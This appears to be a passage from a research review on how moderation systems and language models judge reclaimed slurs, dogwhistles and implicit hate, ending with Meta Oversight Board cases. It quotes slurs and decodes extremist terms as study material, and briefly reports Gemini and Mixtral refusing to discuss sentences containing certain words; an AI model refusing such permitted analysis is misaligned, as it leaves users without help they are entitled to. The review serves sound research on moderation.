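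The researchers asked the systems that could generate text to label each slur as reclaimed or derogatory and give a reason. For the other three, they converted the output to these labels, counting "unsafe" from Llama Guard as "derogatory". Perspective, the baseline, scored near the bottom.

The researchers compared each system's labels with the majority view of the annotators using Cohen's kappa, which, like Krippendorff's alpha, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement:

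$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}$$

Across all three slurs, the systems' kappas ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. A system that labeled half the posts as reclaimed would match the annotators on 45% of posts at the lowest kappa and 65% at the highest, compared with 50% by chance.

About 59% of the posts counted as reclaimed, so a program that always answered "reclaimed" would have been right that often. Only GPT-4o and Omni-Moderation were more accurate, and only with a longer prompt that included definitions.

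WildGuard, which is designed for requests to a chatbot, flagged every reclaimed post and nearly every derogatory one. Llama Guard almost always put the posts it flagged in its hate category, whether the slur was reclaimed or not. Omni-Moderation gave many reclaimed posts high scores for hate or harassment, but it also gave many derogatory uses of the b-word hate scores near zero.

Being built for moderation made no consistent difference. ShieldGemma did better than Gemma 2, WildGuard did worse than WildChat, and the other two pairs were close.

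### Problems with the answer key

The audit is harsher on the models than it looks, because the annotators and the models answered different questions. The annotators assumed that an insider had written each post, then labeled the kind of reclamation, if any. The models' basic prompt didn't mention the author. When the same annotators made no assumption about the author, they called the slur derogatory in 58.5% of their answers. A model that answered "derogatory" might therefore have agreed with people who were asked the same question.

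The audit also counts a post as derogatory if most annotators said it contained neither kind of reclamation. But annotators would naturally give the same answer for a post about cigarettes or a neutral quotation, so a system that correctly classified such a post as not derogatory could be marked wrong.

Chance and Chang found that the systems agreed best with annotators on the b-word and worst on the n-word, where almost every kappa was negative. They suggest that current systems may serve Black users worst. That may be right, but the annotators also agreed with one another most on the b-word and least on the n-word. When Chance and colleagues merged the two kinds of reclamation into one answer, as the audit does, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.21 for the b-word, 0.10 for the f-word and −0.03 for the n-word. If annotators agree no more than they would by chance, the majority label is a poor guide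 to what another insider would think, and matching it would be hard even for an excellent model.

Noisy labels don't explain every poor result. Llama Guard flagged posts containing the f-word or n-word at especially high rates. A system that flags most posts containing a word will flag most of the reclaimed uses, even if the labels misidentify which posts those are.

### Adding definitions to the prompt

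Chance and Chang also tested whether improving the prompt, which they call steering, would help. In the basic prompt, they asked only for a label, a context and a reason. In the steered prompt, they defined "reclaimed" as expressing pride, camaraderie or in-group identity, and "derogatory" as expressing a low opinion. They also told the model to assume the author was an insider, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the definitions from that of the assumption.

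For ShieldGemma, which scores text against a written policy, the researchers instead added a sentence to the policy saying that reclaimed language was not a violation. ShieldGemma's F1 for finding reclaimed posts then rose from 0.45 to 0.64, the largest gain in the audit. This happened in several steps:

1. ShieldGemma gives each post a probability of breaking the policy, and the audit counted anything above 0.5 as derogatory. Before the change, it put many reclaimed posts above that line.
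2. The extra sentence lowered the scores of both classes, by an average of 0.13 for reclaimed posts and 0.06 for derogatory ones.
3. Posts that had been just above 0.5 fell below it, so their labels changed to "reclaimed".
4. Most posts in the test were reclaimed, so more of these changes were likely to be right than wrong, even if ShieldGemma was no better at telling the two classes apart.

A filter that flagged nothing, and so treated every post as reclaimed, would have a precision of 0.59 and a recall of 1, for an F1 of about 0.74. ShieldGemma's improved score is lower than that.

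The extra sentence lowered the average score twice as much for reclaimed posts as for derogatory ones. But for the n-word, the drops were almost equal (0.15 and 0.13), and for the b-word, scores fell more for derogatory posts than for reclaimed ones. Chance and Chang conclude that the change made ShieldGemma less sensitive overall and more likely to miss real derogation.

Among the other systems, F1 rose for GPT-4o, Omni-Moderation and Gemma 2 but fell for Llama 3.1 and WildChat. Llama Guard and WildGuard couldn't be tested this way because their policies aren't in the prompt.

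Steering also changed the reasons models gave. With the basic prompt, models pointed to features such as emoji and hashtags, and often described reclaimed uses of the b-word as affectionate or playful. With the steered prompt, their explanations for all three slurs used words from the definitions, especially "identity", "camaraderie" and "pride". "Reclamatory", which appeared only in the steered prompt, became the most characteristic word in explanations of why a use of the n-word was derogatory.

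Chance and Chang take this as a sign that the models were repeating the definitions rather than using them to separate the cases. The evidence for that is suggestive at best, because a careful judge who applied the definition would also mention pride in both verdicts, either to say that a post expresses it or to say that it doesn't. The researchers acknowledge that word counts can't capture negation or the depth of reasoning. The scores are better evidence, because they show that the new explanations often came without better labels.

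A harder task was to identify which of eight contexts a slur appeared in, such as a quotation, a discussion of the word or a joke. The steered prompt raised GPT-4o's accuracy on this task from 35% to 40% and Gemma 2's from 25% to 41%, but it lowered WildChat's from 28% to 5%, well below the 12.5% expected from random guessing.

A platform couldn't safely adopt the steered prompt as it stands, because a filter that assumes every author is an insider would be just as lenient with outsiders who attack the group. Chance and Chang recommend sending posts to human reviewers when the verdict depends on who is speaking, which makes sense if the reviewers can see more than the text.

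### Disagreement between systems

If moderation systems disagree, a user's post may stay up on one site and be removed from another with the same rules. In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) gave seven systems more than 1.3 million artificial sentences about 125 groups. Most combined a group with a hostile phrase, sometimes followed by a call to action, and the rest were positive or neutral. The average score for the hostile sentences ranged from 0.51 for Perspective to 0.94 for Mistral's moderation service. For hostile sentences about "woke people", OpenAI's moderation service averaged 0.42 and Mistral's averaged 0.94.

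These gaps don't necessarily lead to different decisions, because each system uses the scale differently. Two platforms could remove the same posts if one set its threshold at 0.4 and the other at 0.9. But adjusting thresholds would not fix a disagreement over which groups get more protection, and the gaps between systems varied by group.

The systems also disagreed about praise containing slurs, such as "All [slur] are great people." According to a summary by the Annenberg School for Communication, where the researchers work, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral's moderation service treated these sentences as harmful, while other systems seemed to judge them by their overall sentiment.

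These should not all be counted as false alarms. "All boches are great people" still derogates Germans on most theories, as does "I love boches", and a filter based on sentiment would miss it. But a German could write the same sentence out of pride, in which case Claude and Mistral would be wrong. The sentences have no authors, so the test can't show which systems judged them correctly.

### Other languages and newer models

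Ferrando and colleagues describe MultiPRIDE, a competition in which teams tried to find reclaimed terms for LGBTQ+ people in 4,983 real posts in Italian, Spanish and English. The main score was the average of the F1 scores for posts with reclaimed terms and for all other posts.

| | Italian | Spanish | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among annotators (alpha) | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Share of posts labelled reclaimed | 19% | 15% | 9% |
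| Best score using only the text | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.64 |

Models again did best where people agreed most. In the Italian test data, all 61 posts with a respelled form of one anti-gay slur were reclaimed uses, while 451 of 456 posts with the word "trans" were not. A model could therefore do well on these posts by memorising the words, without learning how people reclaim slurs.

A system can have a decent average score and still perform poorly on reclaimed posts. In *Challenger at MultiPRIDE*, Bayrami Asl Tekanlou, Bakhtiyarzadeh and Razmara (2026) report an average F1 of 0.62 for their system in English, with 0.93 on other posts but only 0.31 on reclaimed ones. The system found about a third of the reclaimed posts.

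The labels aren't always convincing either. In one post that the annotators marked as reclaimed, the writer says they use a slur for transgender people "only in reference to working on my cars", where it is presumably short for "transmission". The "not reclaimed" label also doesn't mean "offensive", since it includes neutral uses of "gay" and "trans". The competition therefore tested whether systems recognise reclamation, not how often they would wrongly remove a post.

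Tedeschini and Fasulo (2026), in *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE*, asked a large language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, to guess from each post and its author's biography whether the author seemed to belong to the LGBTQ+ community or support it. They used the guesses to train part of their system. In development tests, this didn't improve on a simpler system that saw the same biographies. The system trained with the guesses scored 0.88 in Italian and 0.64 in Spanish, compared with 0.90 and 0.67 for the simpler one, and the differences were small enough to be chance. Guessing people's sexuality also raises privacy concerns, which the researchers acknowledge.

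The winning English entry used Claude 4.5 Haiku and a database of reclaimed terms. It was the only entry built on a large language model to win any part of the competition. Claude 4.5 Haiku is a small model from 2025. The main models in Chance and Chang's audit, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, came out in 2024 and are well behind the models of late 2026.

Newer models probably misread fewer quotations and notice more cues such as "some of us", judging by GPT-4's results on counterspeech and the greater robustness of larger models. But no model, however good, can tell from "We boches stick together" whether the author is German, so the audits' error rates will probably fall but not reach zero.

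### Single posts and whole conversations

None of these tests included earlier messages, which a chatbot usually has. Suppose a user describes coming out to their parents, mentions a bar where they feel at home, and then jokingly calls themselves the f-word. The last message alone might look like an insult, but the earlier ones make its meaning fairly clear. The tests' error rates therefore don't measure how often a chatbot would misjudge such a user.

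A longer conversation doesn't always help, since users can lie about who they are. Tests of single posts can't measure this risk or the benefit of real context.

False alarms also take a different form in conversation, where a chatbot that is unsure about a slur can still translate it, explain who uses it, or ask what the user means. It could give a good answer even if it misjudges the user's intent, or judge the intent correctly and still lecture a gay man about a word he has long used for himself.

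A better test would put the same message after several different conversations and score the replies. In some versions, the earlier messages would give good evidence that the user was quoting the slur or reclaiming it. In others, they would be about an irrelevant topic such as the weather, or would contain only a bare claim like "I'm gay, so it's fine". A good model would change its reply in response to the good evidence, give the bare claim only a little weight, and ignore the irrelevant messages.

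## Tests of models on coded and implicit hostility

Tests on reclaimed slurs mostly reveal false alarms, because the model detects the offensive word but misinterprets its use. Coded hostility is more likely to cause misses. For example, a post that blames "cosmopolitans" for ruining the country contains no words that would be on a list of slurs.

A model needs four abilities to judge posts with coded hostility, and tests often combine them into a single score. It has to know that "cosmopolitan" can mean "Jewish", recognize when a sentence uses it that way, avoid flagging a travel magazine that uses the word in its ordinary sense, and find codes that nobody has documented yet.

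### Knowing what a code means

Mendelsohn and colleagues compiled a glossary of 340 English dogwhistles, mostly American, from research papers, journalism and online wikis. Several later studies use this glossary. They tested whether GPT-3, a forerunner of the models behind ChatGPT, could state each hidden meaning. They gave it 12 versions of a prompt, with or without a definition of "dogwhistle" and with or without the word "secretly", as in "'cosmopolitan' secretly means".

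GPT-3 gave the right hidden meaning 8.5% of the time with neither hint and 54.3% with both. It got 80.3% of the dogwhistles right in at least one answer, so it had evidently learned most of the codes from its training text, but it rarely gave their hidden meanings unless the prompt indicated that there was one. It did better on codes from mainstream politics (56.0% of answers) than on codes from the internet (29.4%). Transphobic codes, many of them emoji, were among the hardest.

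de Kock, Talat and colleagues (2025), in *IYKYK* (not the similarly titled study of reclaimed slurs), examined the private vocabulary of two extremist forums, the misogynist Incels and the white supremacist Stormfront. One Incels post described a film about "normies roping and mentalcels going ER". Llama 3.3 translated this as average people forming romantic relationships while isolated intellectuals experience distress or rage. "Roping" actually means suicide, and "going ER" means committing a mass murder of women, after the killer Elliot Rodger. A moderator who relied on the translation would have missed two urgent warning signs.

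Experts checked Llama's definitions of 300 terms from each forum. Llama defined 44.7% of the Incels terms correctly when given only the term and an explanation of in-group language, and 90.3% when given fuller instructions and ten posts containing the term. Its best result for Stormfront was 73.5%, partly because that forum uses more acronyms and symbols. Even many ordinary posts probably wouldn't reveal that "KLASP" stands for "Klannish Loyalty a Sacred Principle".

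A prompt can also supply more general knowledge. In *Cracking the Code*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2025) gave models descriptions of six ways to disguise hostility, including puns, irony and abbreviations such as "WPWW" for "White Pride World Wide". The descriptions improved detection in both Chinese and English.

Some of this knowledge may be missing because developers often filter toxic text out of training data. De Kock and colleagues point out that this filtering, meant to stop models from producing such text, can also make them worse at recognising it. The researchers suggest using separate models for writing and for monitoring. The results for Incels suggest a simpler remedy, since ten example posts in the prompt made up for most of what the model lacked.

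### Spotting a code in context

A model that can define a dogwhistle when asked may still miss it in a sentence. *Silent Signals, Loud Impact* (Kruk, Marchini and colleagues, 2024) tested this on 100 texts, half of which contained a dogwhistle from the glossary. The researchers asked four models whether each text contained a dogwhistle, which expression it was, and what it meant. They also tested 62 online workers, who chose expressions and meanings from a list. The table shows accuracy for the workers and for the two best models, which were given a few worked examples.

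| Question | Online workers | GPT-4 | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a dogwhistle? | 66.8% | 86.6% | 86.7% |
| Which expression is it? | 49.0% | 71.1% | 75.5% |
| What does it mean? | 47.3% | 67.0% | 73.5% |

The models did better than ordinary readers, but dogwhistles are meant to get past ordinary readers, so this result is less impressive than it sounds. The drop from the first row to the second shows that a correct "yes" can be partly luck. In many cases, a model correctly answered that a text contained a dogwhistle but mistook another provocative phrase for it.

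Mendelsohn and colleagues saw a similar error when they gave GPT-4 five real examples. It explained "cosmopolitan elite" and "inner cities" correctly. For "Did you see Kyle?", which sounds like the Nazi slogan "Sieg Heil", it recognized the link to white supremacy but invented a connection to a hand sign. A platform that uses only the label might not notice the mistake, but a user who asked for an explanation would get a false one.

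Perspective, an older filter, scored hateful sentences as less toxic when they contained dogwhistles than when they contained slurs or neutral group names. Mendelsohn and colleagues tested it on 7,665 sentences, made by filling the gaps in 237 hateful templates from HateCheck with the three kinds of term. A somewhat lower score is reasonable when the target is less certain, as in a hateful sentence about "cosmopolitans" that may not be about Jews, but many of the templates would be hostile to whatever group filled the gap. Perspective also scored sentences with some antisemitic slurs lower than the same sentences with the word "Jews", perhaps because it failed to identify the slurs as names for a group.

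### Antisemitism in posts and in news reports

A realistic test requires all these skills at once. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Antisemitism* (Patel, Mehta and Blackburn, 2025) tested eight open models on 11,315 tweets about Jews, Israel and antisemitism. Human annotators had labelled 17% of the tweets antisemitic using the International Holocaust Remembrance Alliance's definition, which is widely adopted but controversial for its treatment of criticism of Israel.

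The best result came from a version of Llama 3.1 prompted to imitate a careful annotator. The prompt instructed the model to look for sarcasm, coded language and quotations, and to consider whether the tweet's author was promoting antisemitism or raising awareness of it. The researchers ran the model 30 times on each tweet and took the majority answer, which gave an F1 of 0.66 for antisemitic tweets, compared with about 0.29 for a program that flagged every tweet.

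The researchers also read 260 tweets that all eight models misjudged. Offensive tone or stereotypes accounted for 28% of these errors, quotations and news reports for 25%, and opinions for 21%. The models flagged a sarcastic post mocking the idea that George Soros controls all Jews, a typo that turned "likes" into a slur, and a baseball player's first name that resembles the same slur. The last two errors don't involve coded language, and a more careful reader would avoid them.

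Models do much better when someone else has already described the hostility. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Antisemitic Incident Classification*, Halevy, Mendelsohn and colleagues (2026) tested models on short reports of nearly 9,000 incidents that two monitoring organisations had recorded as antisemitic. GPT-4o recognised between 91% and 98% of them, depending on the dataset and prompt, and the much smaller Llama 3.2 recognised between 98% and 99.9%.

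To measure false alarms, the researchers had GPT-4o write reports of harmless events such as a Passover seder or a Jewish folk dance class. GPT-4o flagged none of these. Llama flagged 1.6% with a basic prompt and 13.4% when the prompt defined antisemitism and its types. The harmless reports were probably too easy because events like a dance class don't resemble attacks. A harder test would include a report of a synagogue burglary with no known motive.

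Sorting the incidents into types was harder. Definitions raised GPT-4o's average F1 from 56% to 67% on types that mainly involved speech, such as old antisemitic imagery or calls for genocide. They didn't help on types that mainly involved actions, such as assault or vandalism, but labelled examples raised the average F1 on those from 56% to 66%. Definitions probably helped with speech because recognising an old conspiracy theory, for example, takes historical knowledge that a definition can provide.

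### Leaving ordinary uses alone

A system that flags every use of "cosmopolitan" will catch all the coded uses, but it will also flag the innocent ones. Mendelsohn and colleagues warn that innocent uses of many glossary entries, such as "bankers" and "the Federal Reserve", may be more common than coded ones. Only 25 of the 100 texts in the test by Kruk and colleagues used a glossary word innocently, so a high overall score is weak evidence that a model can recognize innocent uses.

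Kruk and colleagues therefore built a second test from 124 real excerpts containing 13 dogwhistles. They told the model what a word meant in code, showed it about ten sentences containing the word, and asked which sentences used the coded meaning. They repeated the question three or five times and kept only the answers that never changed. With this method, up to 96.2% of the uses GPT-4 labeled as coded were in fact coded.

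The method achieved that precision by discarding doubtful cases, which lowered its recall. This suited the researchers, who wanted a clean collection of examples and got 16,550 coded excerpts from about 100,000 taken from Reddit and Congress. A moderator can't discard a doubtful post in the same way, because leaving it up is also a decision.

The researchers checked 400 of the collected examples by hand and found a precision of 85.3%, so about one in seven was wrong. Some of the wrong examples did use a term as code, but with a meaning the glossary didn't list. The glossary defined "terrorist" as code for Muslims, but one Reddit user had written "The terrorists have truly won" about liberals and a supposedly gay cartoon character. Counting such cases as correct raised precision to 89.4%.

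Most of the remaining errors involved speakers who used the coded meaning without endorsing it. In 2001, for example, Cynthia McKinney, a Democratic congresswoman, reported fears in the Muslim world that America's "terrorist campaign" would become a war against Islam. The researchers contrast this with a 2003 speech in which Senator Robert Byrd warned of "terrorists lying in wait", which they count as an intentional dogwhistle. That label is debatable, because Byrd was speaking two years after the September 11 attacks and could have meant actual terrorists.

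Gemini blocked answers about sentences containing words such as "groomers", and Mixtral declined to answer about some containing "fatherless". Such refusals don't help a user who wants to know whether a suspicious phrase is coded.

A benchmark of restaurant and shop reviews shows the trade-off between misses and false alarms in coded language that isn't hostile. In *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"*, Wan, Li and Huang (2026) tested whether models could spot Chinese reviews that hide complaints in puns and misspellings. Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 92% of the coded reviews, the most of any model, but a third of the reviews it flagged weren't coded. DeepSeek-V3.2 caught 79%, and 23% of the reviews it flagged weren't coded.

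### Reading hostility into harmless text

Researchers use the term "implicit hate" for hostility expressed without slurs or open insults, including sarcasm, insinuation, stereotypes and dogwhistles. A model trained to detect it may start to flag any post that mentions a minority.

*ToxiGen* (2022) introduced a dataset of 274,186 machine-generated statements about 13 groups to address older filters' reliance on group names. That reliance could make a filter flag "racism is wrong" and miss the claim that a group had been "bred" to be good at sports. The dataset has as many harmless statements as toxic ones for each group, so a filter can't succeed by reacting to the group's name. Nearly all the statements (98.2%) contain no slurs or swearing.

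*Don't Go To Extremes* (2024) found that language models still mistook harmless text for hate. On two collections of implicit hate, Llama 2 and Mixtral had much higher recall than precision. One typical mistake was flagging a news headline about vandals targeting the home of Black women in Maryland, even though the headline only reports hostility. The same models weren't oversensitive on ToxiGen, whose harmless statements don't mention a minority alongside an unpleasant subject such as vandalism. A developer who tested only on ToxiGen would have missed this problem.

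According to Kim and Lee's *Selective Demonstration Retrieval for Improved Implicit Hate Speech Detection* (2025), heightened sensitivity to toxic words and vulnerable groups leads models to miss hate speech as well as flag harmless text. Kim and Lee improved results by showing the model labelled examples that resembled the new text or concerned similar groups. This presumably helps because the model can compare two sentences about Black women, for example, instead of reacting to the group's name.

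### Finding a new code

Mendelsohn and colleagues also asked GPT-3 to list dogwhistles. It produced 153 of the 340 in their glossary, including 69.4% of those from mainstream politics but only 12.9% of those from the internet. A moderator could use such a list to fill gaps in their knowledge. But the glossary contained only dogwhistles that were already documented, so the test measured recall, not the ability to discover new ones.

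In the extremist vocabulary study, de Kock and colleagues tested whether models could tell if a word belonged to a forum's private language. They used a statistical method to pick 3,050 candidate words from each forum, and experts labelled them. The best model scored an F1 of 80.0% for Incels and 64.4% for Stormfront. The gap is misleading because 46% of the Incels candidates were genuine, compared with 13% of the Stormfront ones, so a program that always answered "yes" would score about 63% for Incels and 23% for Stormfront.

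Familiar spelling also helped models recognize terms from Incels, whose members build new words from parts such as "-cel" and "-maxx". Without those words, the best score fell to 71.0%. Example posts had helped greatly with definitions, but here they led most models to catch more genuine terms and also wrongly accept more ordinary ones. The researchers suggest that seeing posts from an extremist forum made the models more likely to answer "yes".

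*Making FETCH! Happen* (Sasse, Aguirre and colleagues, 2024) tests whether systems can find unknown dogwhistles in huge collections of social media posts, which is harder than starting from a list of candidates. Existing systems got no meaningful results on any of the three collections. The researchers present their own system, EarShot, as a baseline for others to improve on. It combines a language model with a database that finds posts with similar meanings.

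A new code is hard to find because its users want it to look ordinary and can change it once outsiders notice. Kruk and colleagues found the second meaning of "terrorist" only because people reread the model's apparent mistakes. Automatic scoring would have counted those examples as false alarms.

### What context adds

Some hostile remarks contain no coded language. "I'm impressed that your English is so good!" is a compliment when a language teacher says it to a student, but a microaggression when a white employee says it to a Black colleague. A microaggression is an everyday remark that conveys a slight about someone's group, often without the speaker intending it.

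*COBRA Frames* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) introduced a way to represent such differences. Each frame contains a statement, its speaker, listener and situation, and explanations of the speaker's likely intent, the group concerned, any difference in power, what the remark implies, how the listener may feel and act afterwards, and how offensive it is. The researchers used GPT-3.5 to generate roughly 32,000 frames and trained smaller models on them.

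The hardest test used remarks from a website about microaggressions. GPT-3.5 invented one offensive and one harmless setting for each remark, and the final set has the 172 remarks on which three human annotators agreed about both settings. The false alarm rates in the third column are calculated from the published precision and recall.

| Model | Offensive versions flagged | Harmless versions flagged | Accuracy |
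|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, told the setting | 99% | 89% | 55% |
| Trained model, not told the setting | 72% | 72% | 50% |
| Same trained model, told the setting | 99% | 66% | 67% |
| Larger trained model, told the setting | 97% | 54% | 71% |

The 50% in the second row is a mathematical limit that more training can't raise. A model that isn't given the setting judges identical words twice, once when the right answer is "offensive" and once when it is "harmless". If it gives the same answer both times, it gets exactly one right, and if it guesses, it averages one right.

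The first row shows that a model can have the necessary information and hardly use it. GPT-3.5 flagged "Wow! You're so articulate!!" even when a professor said it to a student. Its explanation was that the remark implied people of colour aren't usually articulate, although nothing in the setting mentioned race. The model applied what it had learned such remarks often mean to a case where the evidence didn't support that reading.

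These settings were short, clear descriptions invented by a model, such as "male boss" and "female employee". Real evidence is usually less explicit, and models may give weight to the wrong parts of it. Malik and colleagues found that features of a speaker's dialect changed verdicts on hate speech more often than stating the speaker's ethnicity outright did.

Later methods add two different kinds of context. One is general background about the subject. In *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection*, Brook and Markov (2025) had Gemini write a short note on the people, events and implied meanings in each tweet, then gave a small classifier both the tweet and the note. The average F1 for hateful and harmless tweets rose from 0.72 to 0.75.

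That modest gain was the net result of many changes in both directions. With the notes, the classifier flagged 187 harmless tweets and missed 158 hateful ones that it had previously classified correctly. Together these errors made up 8% of the test. One of the new false alarms was a warning about the damage that becoming a "groyper", a member of a far-right movement, does to people's lives. The note linked groypers to hateful ideas, and the classifier apparently treated those ideas as the author's own. One of the new misses was "Yes kill all Christians", perhaps because the note's long, neutral explanation diluted the threat.

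The other kind of context is the conversation itself. Brook and Markov cite a 2021 study in which Stefano Menini and colleagues had people relabel a set of tweets after seeing the surrounding messages. The share labelled abusive fell from 18% to 10%. If people change so many labels when they see the conversation, a benchmark of isolated posts may be scoring models against wrong labels. However, an automatic classifier did worse when the conversation was added to its input, so a system also has to work out which messages matter.

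### Will better models solve the problem?

Better models will probably solve much of this problem. The studies of hostile language tested models from early 2025 or before, which are far behind those of late 2026. Mistaking a typing error for a slur and inventing a hand sign to explain "Did you see Kyle?" are failures of reading or knowledge, and both should become rarer. The older models improved greatly when given a definition or ten example posts, which a current model with web search could often find itself.

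Models will still miss some new codes because the people using them know their meaning first. But once people explain a code publicly, or use it in enough posts that reveal its meaning, a model can learn it the way an outsider would.

A phrase's coded meaning doesn't show whether a particular author intends it. In the earlier calculation with invented numbers, even a model given the exact rate at which each group uses the phrase would estimate only a 17% chance of a coded use. Improving much on that estimate would require more evidence about the author or the post, such as the message the author was replying to.

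In the study of antisemitic tweets, the annotators could look at attached images, links and replies, while the models saw only the text. One tweet said that a French broadcaster had dismissed a Palestinian journalist for exposing Israel's crimes, and linked to another page. The annotators labelled it antisemitic, but all eight models disagreed. The words alone give little support for the label, which may depend on what the link showed or on how the annotators applied a disputed definition. A better model given only the text still couldn't determine what the link showed or settle the dispute over the definition.

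A platform could supply some of this evidence by passing on the images and the conversation. It would also have to accept "can't tell" as an answer, which the study didn't. Patel and colleagues classed answers such as "Cannot be determined without context" as invalid and left those tweets out of most comparisons. In some cases counted as misses, the model's explanation included a request for more context, which the researchers agreed was necessary.

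## Appeal decisions on ambiguous posts

Models that label isolated posts often lack the images, replies and background that would show what a post means. Meta's Oversight Board usually has all of these. The Board hears appeals from people whose posts Meta removed from Facebook, Instagram or Threads, and from people who reported posts that Meta left up. It questions Meta, commissions linguists and regional experts, and takes public comments. Meta has to carry out the Board's ruling on a post but only has to respond to the Board's wider recommendations.

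The Board publishes its reasons, often including those of members who disagreed. Its decisions therefore show which cues people relied on, while datasets usually record only a verdict.

### Who has to show what a post meant

Meta's current *Hateful Conduct* policy prohibits content that "describes or negatively targets people with slurs". A word counts as a slur if it inherently intimidates and excludes people on the basis of a characteristic such as race or sexual orientation. People may repeat a slur to condemn it or report on it, or use one "self-referentially or in an empowering way", as long as their intention is clear. If it is unclear, Meta "may remove content".

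The person posting therefore bears the risk of being misunderstood, but how much they have to do to avoid it is less certain. An earlier version of the rule required people to "clearly indicate their intent", and Meta told the Oversight Board that this was the user's responsibility. In *Reclaiming Arabic words* (2022), the Board was more lenient and held that users don't have to state their purpose if the context makes it clear. Meta's newer wording, which requires only that the intention be clear, is closer to that view. Neither version protects an honest user whose post is too short to contain any clues to their intent. "We boches stick together" would be such a post if Meta listed "boche" as a slur.

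Meta keeps separate lists of slurs for different "markets", which are combinations of countries and languages. If a post contains no listed slur, the burden shifts to Meta, which may remove "ambiguous or implicit language" only when the context lets it reasonably conclude that the post breaks the rules. This limit is sensible because a great many ordinary posts have a possible hostile reading. But it means that Meta can treat two equally unclear posts in opposite ways because one contains a listed word.

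### A listed word in a political argument

In February 2025, Raila Odinga, a former prime minister of Kenya, was running to chair the African Union. A Facebook user posted a picture of Rigathi Gachagua, a former deputy president, with text about his support for Odinga. Gachagua comes from the Kikuyu ethnic group and Odinga from the Luo, and the user suggested that Gachagua only wanted to become more popular with Luos. Another user mockingly commented that this explanation was meant for "tugeges", a word for Gachagua's supporters, and that the endorsement was aimed at an audience outside Kenya. Meta's software removed the comment and put a strike on the commenter's account. The commenter appealed, and a moderator upheld the removal.

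The word comes from a Kikuyu term for someone "extremely confused to the point of gaping vacantly at the world", according to the Oversight Board's *Comment on Kenyan Politics Using a Designated Slur*. During the 2022 election, many Kenyans used it for Kikuyu voters they thought hadn't considered the consequences of their vote. Meta added it to its slur list for Swahili markets in January 2024, after concluding that people used it to attack Kikuyus for their ethnicity. But the word was also coming to mean a person of any ethnicity who blindly follows a politician.

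The Board asked Meta about the listing in June 2025. Meta reviewed it again, took the word off the list in July, and restored the comment five months after the user posted it. In December 2025 the Board overturned the original removal, with no recorded dissent. It found that the word shouldn't have counted as a slur when the user posted the comment, and arguably not even when Meta listed it. The Board relied on the topic (a political endorsement), the target (a politician's supporters) and experts' evidence about current usage, including that other Kenyan languages have similar words.

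One could still dispute the Board's reading of the comment. Meta described the targets as Gachagua's Kikuyu supporters, so the user may have been mocking their ethnicity as well as their loyalty. Kenya's National Cohesion and Integration Commission, a state agency, warned in June 2024 that the word "demeans and dehumanizes people", although it didn't class it as hate speech. The Board's argument about the list is stronger. If people disagree about what a word means and its meaning is changing, Meta shouldn't remove every post that contains it.

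The software and the moderator both followed their instructions, and the error was in the list. A language model told to treat "tugeges" as a slur could make the same mistake even if it interpreted the comment correctly. Meta audits its lists, but how often it does so depends on the resources it allocates, including regional expertise. In the Oversight Board's *The Most Important Thing* (2026), Rachel Olpengs of a Kenyan free expression coalition predicts that other words will take on new meanings as the next election campaign begins.

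Meta had reason to be careful. Violence after an earlier Kenyan election killed about 1,200 people in 2008, and hate speech was one of the causes. The Board accepted Meta's decision to use automatic removal in Kenya well before the 2027 elections, but warned that such removal can suppress legitimate speech.

The Board also recommended giving users a chance to correct a post themselves. Meta's *Comment on Kenyan Politics Using a Designated Slur* (2025) points to a short course that lets people erase a first strike. In three months of 2025, more than 7.1 million eligible Facebook users opened the notice about their violation, and over 80% of those who started the course finished it. The course is useful for people who break a rule by accident, but the Kenyan commenter would have had to study a rule the comment hadn't broken.

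### Monkey emojis and no listed word

Meta made the opposite mistake with two posts from May 2025. The Oversight Board's *Emojis Targeting Black People* (2026) describes both.

In Brazil, a Facebook user posted a clip from the film *The Hangover* in which two men argue over who owns a monkey. The user labelled the men "Barcelona" and "Real Madrid", added text about boys rising to prominence in Brazilian football, and captioned the post with a single monkey emoji. In Ireland, an Instagram user posted a video condemning teenagers who shouted a racist slur at a Black woman. A commenter rejected the message, hoped the situation would "blow up", and looked forward to "glorious fun" in the street with "all the [monkey emojis]".

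The emoji alone would have been weak evidence. The Board looked at the most popular public posts containing it and found that most were memes, pranks or videos of actual monkeys. In discussions of Black people, some users posted it to dehumanise them, while others posted it to talk about racism they had encountered. Some users who appeared to be Black also used it to refer to themselves, though the Board couldn't verify their identities.

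The meaning of the posts depended on other cues. The Irish comment was a reply to a video about racism, and its author was looking forward to something happening to people in the street, so the emojis could hardly refer to animals. The Brazilian joke requires more background knowledge, because a reader has to know that many of the young Brazilians whom European clubs recruit are Black, and that rival fans have compared Black players such as Vinícius Júnior to monkeys. A reader who doesn't know this could take the clip for a joke about greedy clubs.

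Several checks failed. Meta's classifier, the software that scores posts against its rules, flagged both posts as possible violations but then rated the Brazilian one acceptable. It took no action on the Irish one because it couldn't identify the comment's language as English with enough confidence. A routing fault sent the Brazilian post to a reviewer who didn't know Portuguese. Human reviewers left both posts up on appeal, although they were instructed to consider the whole context and their guidance listed the monkey emoji as a possible racial comparison.

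Meta removed the posts in July 2025, after the Board took up the cases. The Board agreed in February 2026 that both were hateful, and again recorded no dissent. It also decided that a warning screen wouldn't have been enough, because the posts encouraged hostility towards Black people.

Meta told the Board that its classifiers prioritise explicit violations to avoid wrongful removals. That is sensible, because many monkey emojis are innocent. But human review didn't correct two kinds of mistake. In Kenya, a listed word outweighed everything else in the conversation, and in Brazil and Ireland, the conversation wasn't enough for removal without a listed word.

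### Agreeing on the message but not the response

The Oversight Board's *Posts Displaying South Africa’s Apartheid-Era Flag* (2025) concerns two Facebook posts from the weeks before South Africa's 2024 election. One showed a white soldier holding the country's old flag and asked people to share it if they had "served under this flag". The other showed the flag with apartheid-era pictures, including a whites-only beach and white children beside a Black man on an ice cream bicycle. Its caption called these the "good old days" and told people to "read between the lines", followed by winking-face and "OK" emojis. Meta left both posts up.

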